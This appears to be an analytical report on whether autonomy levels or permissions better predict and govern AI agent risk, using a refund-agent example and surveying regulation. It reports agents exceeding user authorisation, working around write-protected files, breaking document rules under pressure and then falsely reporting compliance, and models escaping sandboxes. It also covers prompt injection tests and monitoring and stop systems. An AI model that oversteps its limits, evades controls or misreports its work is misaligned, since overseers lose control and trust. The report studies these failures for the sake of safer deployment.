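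Auto mode stopped 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%) in the experiment with paid testers. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 it missed, so having a person check every command as well would have raised the total to just 89.6%. Auto mode did worse in an earlier test, missing 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far, according to gu-log (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's results from March.

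Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the sessions in auto mode. This is some of the only evidence on harm under different approval settings, and it conflicts with using autonomy levels to predict risk. The rate was lower in auto mode, even though an agent in that mode seeks less human approval and so would have a higher autonomy level.

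However, the comparison is heavily confounded. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. If users follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work where mistakes are serious. The figures also cover only flagged sessions from customers who had agreed to share data, so they aren't incident rates for either setting.

In prompt injection tests, however, the reviewer added little protection. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, made 720 attack attempts, and none succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. But even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09% succeeded on average, so the models resisted almost all of these attacks without the reviewer.

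Willison (2026), in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that automated review is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it. He wants independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He worries that an agent could follow a software package's instructions to download a second package that steals data, because each step looks like normal setup. He would rather run agents without access to anything that could cause harm if an attack succeeded.

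### Asking a person less often

Automated review can also help people by asking them about fewer actions. For a system in which a model chooses what to send to a person and the person decides:

share of dangerous actions stopped = share sent to the person × share the person rejects

Suppose a person rejects 17% of dangerous actions when prompts are rare and 5% after dozens of prompts, as in Anthropic's experiment. A model that keeps prompts rare but sends the person 90% of the dangerous actions would stop about 15% of them. Asking the person about every action would stop 5% late in a long session, and the model could match that by sending on only about 30% of the dangerous actions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of reviewer fatigue, and adds that attackers could flood a reviewer with requests.

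This calculation assumes that people stay alert if they see fewer prompts, and the evidence for that is mixed. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, randomly assigned 450 people to different versions of an agent that spoke for them in a group chat. Some had to approve every message, and others only those in which a model detected sensitive information. Those who saw fewer requests felt more in control and were better at spotting privacy leaks. But in Yan's experiment, people who received 10 prompts approved slightly more of the unrequested actions than people who received 18. That session lasted only about 11 minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to matter.

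### When an approval level describes real supervision

Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, identifies four requirements for oversight: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, a clear enough view of its actions, meaningful control, and intervention in time. An approval gate gives the reviewer control and a chance to intervene in time, but it doesn't tell them what the system can and can't do, and a prompt that shows only a command may give them little view of its actions.

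Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who supervise AI agents also lose skill and attention over time, much as plant operators and drivers using Level 2 automation do. They recommend training reviewers, rotating them and slowing them down at important moments. These suggestions are reasonable, but this is a position paper and doesn't test them.

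In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about different ways that agents fail. The failures these users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice, so a user who monitors an agent and interrupts it may catch many small mistakes but miss the serious ones.

An approval level is more likely to describe real supervision if prompts are rare and the person can see what will happen. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether the user could recover from an action. At the online shop, "this deletes 4,000 orders and there is no backup" would be much easier to judge than the database command alone. *Let the Agent Do It?* also warns that people may keep approving actions out of habit or pressure to deliver, so a long record of approvals is poor evidence that someone trusts the agent.

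The autonomy level also has to reflect the settings people use. About 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts bypassed, so the product's approval feature isn't evidence of supervision in those sessions. Asking users to report the level may not work well either. When Wu and colleagues tested a survey question based on Feng and colleagues' five roles, people found the options slow and difficult to interpret, and the researchers replaced them with a simpler scale.

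The most direct test is to measure how many bad actions reviewers catch. A company could copy Anthropic's experiment by occasionally showing its staff a dangerous request that does nothing if they approve it. If staff reject only 14% of these requests, the company should treat the agent as close to level 5 when it estimates risk, even if the agent asks permission before every action.

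## Whether agents stay within their stated limits

Reviewers often miss dangerous actions, so the risk depends heavily on whether agents attempt them. Agents' behavior matters especially for permission grades. A shop might tell its refund agent never to pay more than $50 and record that as a $50 limit. The grade is accurate only if the payment software enforces the limit or the agent obeys it. Several experiments from 2026 measured how often agents obey such limits.

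### Overstepping on everyday tasks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user authorised. They expanded these into AuthorizationBench, a test of 286 tasks, mostly by varying the setting, the stakes or the pressure on the agent. In one task, a user asks an agent to diagnose a programming error and lets it consult an online forum. The agent finds the right fix, but also posts sensitive code on the forum from the user's account.

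The user never told the agent not to post. The limits in AuthorizationBench likewise generally follow from the request, without an explicit ban. The researchers left the forbidden actions technically possible to see what agents do when only the instruction restrains them. Agents could also finish every task in a permitted way.

The study covered four models in three agent frameworks, with each model at low and high reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and framework to 26.6% for the worst. The tasks come from cases where agents had already overstepped, so these rates aren't estimates for ordinary work. An AI model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them agreed with it about overstepping in 97.

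Agents that completed their task were no more likely to stay within their authority, and they overstepped it in 19.1% of completed runs. More reasoning made no overall difference either, with overstepping in 19.3% of runs at low effort and 19.1% at high effort.

Zhang and colleagues also compared matched pairs of tasks. Agents overstepped their limits in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressures, such as a vague request or an official procedure that was slower than a shortcut, and in 17.6% of runs when the pressure came from malicious instructions planted in material they read. Protections designed mainly against attackers, such as Meta's Rule of Two, would therefore not prevent much of this overstepping.

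In other pairs, the forbidden action did direct harm in one version, such as losing money or leaking private data, and no direct harm in the other. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of the harmful versions and 20.8% of the harmless ones, a difference that could be due to chance. If agents don't hold back much more when the stakes are high, the damage depends largely on what they have access to, which is a good reason to expect permissions to predict severity.

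### Asking the user first

The result most relevant to autonomy is that agents overstepped less often when they asked the user questions. They could contact a simulated user at any time, and did so before finishing the task in 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the others. After adjusting for the model, framework, reasoning effort and subject area, Zhang and colleagues found that the odds of overstepping were 40% lower when the agent asked (odds ratio 0.60, 95% confidence interval 0.48 to 0.75).

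This fits the idea that agents are safer when they involve people, but it doesn't show that asking causes restraint. The agents chose when to ask, and the adjustment doesn't account for differences between individual tasks. An obvious gap in a request might prompt a question and also be easy to handle properly, while many agents might overstep a subtle boundary without asking. Asking would then be associated with less overstepping even if the answers changed nothing.

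Agents asked at least one question in 313 of the runs where they overstepped, but in 214 of these (68%) they asked only after the first forbidden action. Counting those 214 as runs without a question would be unfair, because an agent that oversteps on its second action has had almost no time to ask, while one that never oversteps has the whole run. It would make asking look far more effective, with overstepping in about 5% of runs with a question and 25% of the rest.

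Asking more questions didn't reliably mean less overstepping when the same models did the same tasks at two levels of reasoning effort. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol asked before finishing in 51% of runs, up from 36%, and its overstepping fell from 17.0% to 13.9%. Claude Sonnet 5 also asked in 51% of runs, up from 40%, but its overstepping rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

The simulated user was also better at overseeing agents than most real users. It never got tired and refused every forbidden action that an agent proposed, whereas people in Yan's experiment approved many of the assistant's unrequested actions. A proper test would randomly assign agents either to ask real people before acting or to work alone on the same tasks.

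### Authorization drift

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem but defines the boundary in more detail. The boundary covers the data an agent may read, the tools it may use, the scope of its task, and how long it may continue working. Authorization drift occurs when an agent crosses any of these limits while pursuing the user's goal, without an attacker's involvement.

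In one task, a user asked for a poll to schedule a meeting and for the winning time once four people had voted. One agent did this, but also sent calendar invitations in the user's name and saved a summary. The scheduling tool's output had included a recommendation to send invitations, but the user hadn't asked for them.

The test contains 648 tasks, and the researchers analysed 25,207 runs by 13 models. In the basic setup, the models crossed a boundary in 3% to 61% of runs. The six models that completed more than 90% of their tasks each crossed a boundary in at least 43% of runs.

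These rates are much higher than in AuthorizationBench, probably in part because Cao and colleagues built a stress test. They put a tempting shortcut in every task, and revised a task or sent it for human review if trial agents rarely took it. Most limits were also unstated professional norms, which reasonable people could interpret differently. A person who audited 20 tasks found that the planned permitted route worked in only 14. Still, on 86% of tasks, at least one run by some model succeeded without crossing a boundary, so drift was usually avoidable.

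In both studies, agents often overstepped without an attacker, including when they did the assigned job well. The results also suggest that a given agent tends to overstep repeatedly on the same tasks. The three models that drifted most did so in roughly 83% to 86% of runs on tasks where they drifted at least once. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 tasks three times with every combination of model, effort and framework, and the agent overstepped at least once in about 24% of the agent and task pairs. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overstepping, the figure would be 47%. Running an agent several times on the exact job it will do could therefore reveal more than its average score on a general test.

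The results of the drift study and AuthorizationBench seem to conflict on whether more capable agents overstep more. Across the 13 models in the drift study, those that completed more tasks also drifted more, with a correlation of 0.86. In AuthorizationBench the correlation was zero. This difference is probably mostly due to the range of models tested. The drift study included a model that completed only 27% of its tasks, and an agent that does very little has few chances to overstep. Among the six most capable models in that study, completion rates were nearly identical but drift ranged from 43% to 61%.

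The same problem can make a safeguard look better than it is. When Cao and colleagues put one model in a framework that separates planning from execution, drift fell from 61% to 8% of runs, but task completion also fell, from 93% to 24%.

The most common kind of drift was reading data that the task didn't require, and it tended to happen fairly early in a run. In one example, an agent that only had to draft a follow-up email searched private customer records and a manager's mailbox. Human approval of the finished email would have come too late to prevent either search. A mail account without access to the manager's messages would have prevented the mailbox search.

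### Limits that someone has written down

Agents obey explicit limits more often than implied ones, although the size of the difference varies a lot. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 76 ordinary tasks, with and without a statement of what the user had authorised. Removing the statement raised the rate of overstepping by 12 to 17 percentage points for each of three models in Claude Code, including one that went from 0.0% to 17.1%. But the effect for that model was only 2.6 points in a larger set of tasks, where the wording, files and distractions also varied.

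Qu and colleagues found an even larger difference between frameworks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but 1.1% in OpenHands, which Qu and colleagues describe as asking before it continues. Autonomy might explain the gap, but the two products also differ in other ways. In AuthorizationBench, OpenHands's rate was 18.1%, slightly below the 19.6% for Anthropic's framework, so its advantage may depend on the settings or the tasks.

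A written rule doesn't work equally well on every model. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) had three models continue 100 real coding sessions, with another AI model simulating the user and the computer. When the task required a change to a write-protected file, the models tried to get around the protection in 87% to 94% of runs, though an agent could reasonably have taken the protection for a fault. After the researchers added a written rule against changing such files, two models stopped completely, but the third still broke the rule in 13 of 100 runs.

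Where a rule appears can matter even more than whether it is written down. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. In one version the user stated the rule, and in another the same rule was in an internal document that the task mentioned. The researchers also varied how hard they pushed the agent to finish. In the persistent condition, its instructions were to continue until the task was done, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

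| Where the rule was | Violations without the push | Violations with the push |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| Internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In the persistent condition, 98.3% of violations of rules stated in documents came after the text of the rule had appeared in the agent's input. In one run, a research grant needed two signatures but had only one. The agent stopped twice, but after the second reminder it paid by using an exception meant for payments that a bank had returned. When the user stated the rule directly, the same model kept refusing to pay through all six reminders.

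This experiment is close to a fair test of autonomy because the agent's tools and data stayed the same while it was pushed harder to work independently. Violations rose by about a third for rules in documents and by four-fifths for rules in the user's instruction. However, nobody could intervene in either condition, so the experiment measures the effect of pressure to finish but not the effect of supervision. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) similarly reports that in real use, persistence gave long-running models more opportunities for unwanted actions. The company temporarily paused internal access to one model after failures that its earlier tests had missed.

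Checking an agent's work by reading its own reports may not help much. An AI judge examined 178 violations that occurred only in the persistent condition, and in 60 of them the agent falsely stated in its final report that it had complied.

The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. Without the push, six models broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs, while the other six did so in at most 6.2%.

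### Grading stated and enforced limits

The refund agent shows how this affects each grade. Suppose 100 customers a month ask for refunds of more than $50, and the agent breaks its $50 limit at the average rates Lee and colleagues found. These figures are only illustrative, since the tasks in that study forced a conflict between the rule and the goal.

| Where the $50 limit is | Overpayments in an ordinary run | Overpayments when pushed to finish |
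|---|---|---|
| The shop's written procedures | 32 | 44 |
| The user's instruction | 5 | 9 |
| The payment provider's software | 0 | 0 |

A permission grade of "$50 limit" would be badly wrong in the first two of the three cases. Even the five overpayments could be very expensive, because a stated limit doesn't cap the size of a payment that ignores it. Graders should therefore treat the agent as able to pay whatever its account allows, and record the instruction separately.

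The table also shows how autonomy and permissions might interact. Pushing the agent to work independently affects overpayments when the limit is only stated, but not when software reliably blocks them. An assessor who knew only the autonomy level would miss this difference. An autonomy grade is similarly incomplete if only an instruction requires the agent to wait for approval, as was the case when OpenClaw deleted Yue's email.

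The zeros in the last row hold only if the payment software is configured correctly. The write-protected file in Lim and Neo's experiment shows how that can fail. If an agent's account has the right to remove a protection, the protection works only as long as the agent leaves it in place. PocketOS had a similar problem when its agent found a token that could do far more than anyone realised. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged agents had at times reached systems outside their intended scope during its internal testing. The company responded by tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions.

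Some limits are also hard to enforce with permissions. In one AuthorizationBench task, a user asks an AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI agent must not send the whole export, which includes unreleased recordings and guest lists. Both actions involve reading the same records and messaging the same person. A company could prevent the leak by giving the AI agent a file that contains only the dates, but somebody would have to foresee the problem and prepare the file. Otherwise, the private material is safe only if the AI agent understands what the user meant or a person reads the message before it goes out.

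## Using levels or permissions to decide on deployment

A company has to decide whether to release an agent before anyone knows how often that agent will cause incidents. It can use a deployment gate, a rule for what the company must show before it releases an agent or gives it more scope. The grade that best predicts incidents may not make the best gate, because people have to be able to apply the rule.

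### Four tests for a deployment gate

Four questions are useful for comparing gates:

- Can the company check the condition before release?
- Can software enforce it while the agent is running?
- Does the result still hold after someone changes the model or its tools?
- How easily could a team pass without making the agent any safer?

Suppose the online shop will release its refund agent only if the agent can't pay more than $50 without approval. If the payment provider enforces the limit, an employee can test it in a few minutes by trying to pay $51 without approval, and the result will still hold when the shop switches to a new model.

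If the limit is only an instruction, the shop has to test the model's behaviour and repeat the tests after every update. Even a perfect score leaves some doubt. When an agent obeys in all of *n* independent tests, the highest violation rate that fits the result at 95% confidence is about:

3 ÷ *n*

After 300 perfect tests, the agent could still break the rule 1% of the time.

The agent could get around the enforced limit by settling a $200 complaint with four payments of $50, so the shop would also need a limit on the total for each order.

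### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates that set the highest autonomy level at which an agent may operate. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as the AI evaluation group METR, or a company.

The developer would give the issuer a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The issuer would then run its own private tests. If the agent passed, other developers and other agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

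At level 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is an approver, so tests of a refund agent would have to show that it stops before consequential actions. But Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not reliably identify which actions are consequential. A certificate based on tests of the agent's judgement has the same statistical problem as the $50 instruction. Software that holds every refund until someone approves it would be much better evidence.

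A certificate covers one combination of model, prompts, tools and environment, and lapses if any of them changes. For example, a new tool that can alter a database creates new situations in which the agent should ask before acting. Feng and colleagues sensibly suggest a faster renewal for minor updates, but companies may adjust prompts and connectors every week. If every adjustment required renewal, the agent would rarely have a valid certificate. Exempting most adjustments would avoid this, but the certificate would soon be applied to a version of the agent that nobody had tested.

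A developer could also game the certificate by adding an approval prompt that users click through without reading. The agent would behave as certified, but with almost no supervision.

### Controls that increase with autonomy

Reavis proposes six levels, each with its own controls, that companies could apply themselves. The levels are numbered differently from Feng and colleagues' five.

| Level | What the agent may do | Main controls | Who approves its release |
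|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Give information only | Checks for errors and leaks | Not specified |
| 1 | Act once a person approves each action | Approval gate | Business owner |
| 2 | Carry out a plan that a person has approved | Monitoring, cancellation, rollback | Manager and security team |
| 3 | Act alone within set boundaries | Enforced boundaries, escalation, logs | Formal review board |
| 4 | Act alone across a broad area | Continuous monitoring, fast off switch | Executives, who accept the risk in writing |
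| 5 | Set its own goals | None adequate yet | Nobody, since Reavis advises companies against it |

A level 1 agent might need a review once a year, and a level 4 agent once a week. Reavis offers the scheme as a draft for discussion, without evidence that it reduces incidents. But unlike a list of permissions, it requires a manager to persuade more senior people before giving an agent more autonomy, and it requires somebody to find the staff to monitor the agent.

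Level 3 depends heavily on permissions. In one of Reavis's examples, an agent approves expenses of up to $1,000 and passes larger ones to a person. Someone who knew only that the agent was at level 3 would not know whether the limit was $1,000 or $1 million. Reavis insists that software enforce such boundaries.

Reavis therefore suggests matching controls to the type of action as well as the level. An agent that makes payments might need approval for each payment at level 1, limits on batches at level 2, and limits on amounts and vendors at level 3. It could also drop automatically from level 3 to level 1 during a security incident. Reavis leaves open how an auditor would verify that an agent really operates at its stated level, which is a serious problem if that level is used to decide on deployment.

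### Capability thresholds

AI developers also set their own conditions for deployment, but most are based on what a model could do rather than what a product allows it to do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine developers whose policies include capability thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company doesn't deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches a "Critical" threshold also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules.

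In September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model because of its cybersecurity abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that "with the right tools and access" the model can find new software vulnerabilities and turn them into working attacks on many well-defended targets, without human direction.

The shop needs to know what tools and access its agent has. An agent running on Astra has little opportunity to attack anyone if its only tool is for $50 refunds, while an agent running on a much weaker model could delete the shop's orders if it had a password that allowed it to. A developer's approval of a model is therefore poor evidence that a particular deployment is safe. The threshold still matters because a more capable model may find gaps in the limits the shop has put on its agent, so the shop should test those limits again before switching to such a model.

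Thresholds based on whether an agent can finish a task alone have another weakness. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only one click of approval could stay below such a threshold and still be about as risky as one that crosses it.

### Widening permissions in steps

Official advice tends to favour starting agents with narrow permissions. Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, advises organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and outside systems at the planning stage. It treats risk as depending on the agent's autonomy and on the scope and reversibility of its actions. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* adds that organisations should deploy agents gradually, according to the level of risk, and monitor them continuously.

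In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA announced guidance written with five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (CISA, 2026). Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* summarises the advice as using agents mainly for low-risk tasks, denying them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems, and deploying them incrementally. The agencies' agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't show how much staged access reduces incidents.

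A company could start with a read-only trial, in which the agent sees real cases and records what it would do while employees do the work. Comparing the agent's decisions with the employees' gives evidence about its errors without letting it change anything. But people have little reason to trick an agent that can't give them money, so a trial is likely to underestimate fraud. The agent also needs to be unable to send out what it reads.

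The company could then let the agent act, but require approval for anything irreversible. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), similarly recommends human approval at significant checkpoints. Reversibility is a useful guide to where to put those checkpoints, but it isn't the same as importance. For example, the agent can't unsend an email about a delivery date, but requiring approval for every such email would waste a lot of time.

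Payment protocols offer a more precise kind of permission. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses mandates, which are digitally signed records of what a customer has authorised. A customer who is present signs for the exact items and price. A customer can also sign in advance, with conditions such as a price limit, so that an agent can buy concert tickets, for example, as soon as they go on sale.

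A seller or payment company can check that nobody has altered the signed mandate and that the purchase matches it. Someone's software still has to reject purchases that don't match, because the signature alone doesn't block a bad payment. A vague mandate also offers little protection, since permission to spend $500 on travel would cover a ticket to the wrong city.

### OpenAI's ban on internet access during training

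OpenAI applies a permission rule to its most capable models before they become products. In October 2026, after a series of incidents, the company said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, makes the rule part of a sequence that runs from research to staff use, then to public release.

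According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. A sandbox restricts the model's permissions, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break through these barriers.

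This is a good gate in most respects because engineers can test it before training starts, software enforces it, and the rule is the same for every model in training. A stronger model might still find a gap, which is why the continual attacks matter.

The rule is easier to game because it covers only training. Once OpenAI's staff use a model for ordinary work, it can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. A team that found the rule inconvenient would have a reason to move a model into staff use early. Before that move, OpenAI requires a safety review of the model and its safeguards, including tests of whether the model evades restrictions. The company conducts this review itself, with oversight from a board committee, so outsiders have to trust that it is strict.

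Autonomy is part of the reason for the ban. OpenAI points out that training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually, and that research can involve much larger groups of agents than its products do. It once used 10,000 agents on a mathematical problem. A drawback of the ban is that a model learning to search the web presumably has to practise on stored pages or a simulated search engine.

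OpenAI also has to notice when the isolation fails. On 20 September, a research model gained limited internet access. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the job.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Output also halts if the central system breaks down. Noticing a problem and deciding to stop the model take additional time. OpenAI has removed some of that delay by stopping a job automatically when monitoring detects internet access. Detection can take much longer than 35 seconds. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models entered other organisations' live systems without authorisation in three incidents, one of which went undetected for months.

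OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes a broader requirement that developers have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. The company says it is still working towards full safety cases. Documentation could cover matters that a network boundary can't, such as how staff investigate a model's misbehaviour, but checking it takes more judgement.

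### A customer-service agent, from drafts to refunds

The shop could expand its customer-service agent's job in four steps. The table uses Reavis's levels, which apply to the new action at each step.

| Step | New permission | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Draft replies for employees to send | Read the current customer's orders | 0 |
| Send routine replies | Email that customer | 3 |
| Propose refunds for employees to approve | Refund the original card after approval | 1 |
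| Issue small refunds alone | Refund up to $50 per order and $1,000 a day without approval | 3 |

The permission gate for drafting requires proof that the agent can't send anything or open another customer's orders. An employee can test both with the agent's own credentials. An autonomy gate requires someone to read the drafts, which is reasonable but harder to enforce. Under either gate, a busy employee can still send a bad draft without reading it.

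Before letting the agent send replies, the shop needs to know how often its drafts would mislead customers. The share of drafts that employees send unchanged is poor evidence because of approval fatigue. An experienced employee should instead check a random sample. If 300 drafts contain no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or two misleading emails a day if the shop sends 200. That may be acceptable for delivery dates but not for advice on a product's safety, so the shop could begin by letting the agent answer delivery questions.

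Both gates could easily block too much at this step. If every irreversible action needed approval, so would every email, and a level 3 agent needs a formal review board, which seems excessive for emails about delivery dates. A narrow permission is more useful. If the agent can read only the current customer's orders and send email only to the address on file, hidden instructions in a message can't make it send that customer someone else's address.

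For refunds with approval, the level falls from 3 to 1 because a person approves each payment, so a gate based only on levels would require less senior approval for refunds than for delivery emails. The permission gate correctly treats access to money as a major change and requires the payment provider to reject any refund that an employee hasn't approved from a separate account. The provider must also send money only to the original card.

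The autonomy gate can still be useful if it covers how well people review refund requests. The shop should know who reviews them, how many each reviewer handles in an hour, and how many deliberately wrong requests reviewers catch in a test. If reviewers approve most of the wrong requests, the shop should fix the review process before adding more refunds to their queue.

To judge whether the agent can issue small refunds alone, the shop could have someone decide a sample of cases without seeing the agent's proposals. Suppose the agent proposes 30 refunds a day, averaging $25, and 12 of 600 turn out to be wrong. That is an error rate of 2%:

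- **Expected loss without review:** 30 × 2% × $25 = $15 a day
- **Cost of review:** 30 × 3 minutes at $20 an hour = $30 a day

Reviewing every small refund would cost twice as much as the errors, even if the reviewer caught them all. The true error rate could be as high as about 3.5%, but even then the loss would be $26 a day, less than the cost of review. Requiring approval for every small refund would therefore be too restrictive.

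But the sample comes from a period when people approved every refund. Once customers learn that small refunds are automatic, more of them may invent complaints. The shop could start by automating refunds of up to $20 and raise the limit only if the error rate stays low. Meanwhile, the daily cap limits the direct loss to $1,000.

A permission gate might not flag this step, because the agent's account could already make refunds and its list of tools would look the same after the shop removed the approval requirement. On Reavis's scale, the agent moves from level 1 to level 3, which requires a review board, a way to pass difficult cases to a person, and records of the agent's decisions. The board would have reason to ask who watches the agent on Saturday night, since the cap allows a loss of $2,000 over an unwatched weekend. It should also decide who is responsible for customers whose refunds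 the agent wrongly refuses, because a spending limit doesn't detect those refusals.

If the shop changes the agent's model, an employee can recheck the $50 limit in minutes. But the 2% error rate applies only to the old model, so employees should go back to approving small refunds until the shop has a sample of the new model's decisions.

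## Using levels or permissions in law and regulation

The shop can recheck its refund limit whenever it changes models, but a regulator has to write one rule for thousands of companies, most of whose agents it will never see. The rule has to make clear which agents it covers and who is responsible for their mistakes. After an incident, an investigator has to be able to prove that the agent was covered. The definition of a covered agent also has to keep working when agents are updated, which happens often.

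A rule based on autonomy, such as one for "agents that act without approval", helps assign responsibility because it directs attention to whoever should have been supervising. But a log that shows an employee clicking "approve" doesn't prove that the employee read the request. It is easier to prove that a rule based on permissions applies, such as one for "agents that can make payments", because the payment provider knows what rights the agent's account had. However, that rule doesn't settle whether the shop, the agent's developer or the model's developer should cover a wrongful refund.

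### Rules for cars, drones and payments

Laws on self-driving cars combine levels and permissions. Under the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle passes the self-driving test if it has a feature designed to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. The result depends on the location and circumstances, so a car could pass for motorways but fail for towns.

Each authorisation also states whether the feature needs a "user-in-charge". SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a law firm's summary, gives the official examples. A motorway chauffeur system needs a user-in-charge because somebody has to drive the rest of the journey, while a self-driving airport shuttle doesn't. A company, known as the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and a vehicle with no user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator. The Act needs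 only these two categories, rather than SAE International's six levels, because the main legal question is whether anyone on board has to be able to drive.

The user-in-charge generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself. The Act removes this protection if the feature is running outside its authorised places or conditions because someone deliberately interfered with the equipment, and the user either did it or knew about it. A software fault that switched the feature on in the wrong place would not remove the protection. A similar rule for agents could protect a customer whose agent exceeded its spending limit, unless the customer had tampered with the limit.

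The UK scheme is largely untested, since in 2025 the government expected it to be fully in force only in the second half of 2027. California has had driverless cars on its roads for years. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. Manufacturers must also specify the operational design domain. Autonomy therefore determines which permit a company needs, and the domain limits what the company can do with it. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits in October 2023, partly because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information.

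EU drone law relies less on autonomy. A drone that weighs under 25 kg, stays within the pilot's sight and flies no higher than 120 metres can usually fly without prior authorisation, subject to some other conditions. Riskier flights usually need approval based on a risk assessment, and carrying passengers requires a certified aircraft and operator. Autonomy mainly affects whether a flight qualifies for the lowest-risk category, where a drone can follow a preset route only if the pilot can intervene. Inspectors can check most of these limits with a scale and an altitude record. AI agents have no equivalent of weight, though a spending cap is probably the closest thing.

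Payment law considers both whether the customer consented and how much was paid. Under EU rules, a bank may skip its usual identity check for contactless payments of up to €50, until they add up to €150 or there have been five in a row. If a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to show that it authenticated the payment properly, and a record that someone used the card isn't necessarily enough.

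These rules don't fit agents perfectly. Suppose a customer gives an agent a debit card to buy a $300 flight, and it buys one for $900. Under US rules, if a customer lends a card to a relative who spends more than agreed, the customer is liable until they tell the bank that the relative may no longer use the card. Regulators wrote this rule for people, and it is unclear whether it covers agents. If it does, the customer would be liable for the full $900 despite setting a $300 limit.

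### How the EU AI Act treats autonomy

The EU AI Act is a binding law that covers AI in general. It defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but it sets no levels. The definition covers both an assistant that drafts emails and an agent that pays refunds overnight.

Short of a ban, the Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment, or because its provider intends it for a use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), human involvement "has no effect on the classification" of a system intended for a listed use, so a provider can't get the system out of the high-risk category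 just by requiring someone to approve its output.

The Act's classifications can differ from what a permission grade would suggest. Paying refunds isn't a listed use, so the shop's refund agent is probably not high-risk, however much it can spend. If the shop also had an agent that ranked job applicants, that agent would be high-risk even if it could only read applications and a manager made every decision. The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database wouldn't be high-risk just because it could delete live data. These differences make sense because the Act is meant to protect people's rights as well as their property, and an unfair ranking can keep someone from getting a job even if the agent changes nothing in a database.

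Human involvement can still help a provider qualify for an exemption. A system intended for a listed use can be exempt if it does only a narrow procedural task, improves work a person has finished, looks for unusual patterns in past decisions, or prepares for a human assessment. Sorting school applications by grade could qualify. Recommending what to do in a particular case can't count as preparation, even if a person makes the final decision, because the recommendation influences that decision too much. Systems that profile people can't use these exemptions.

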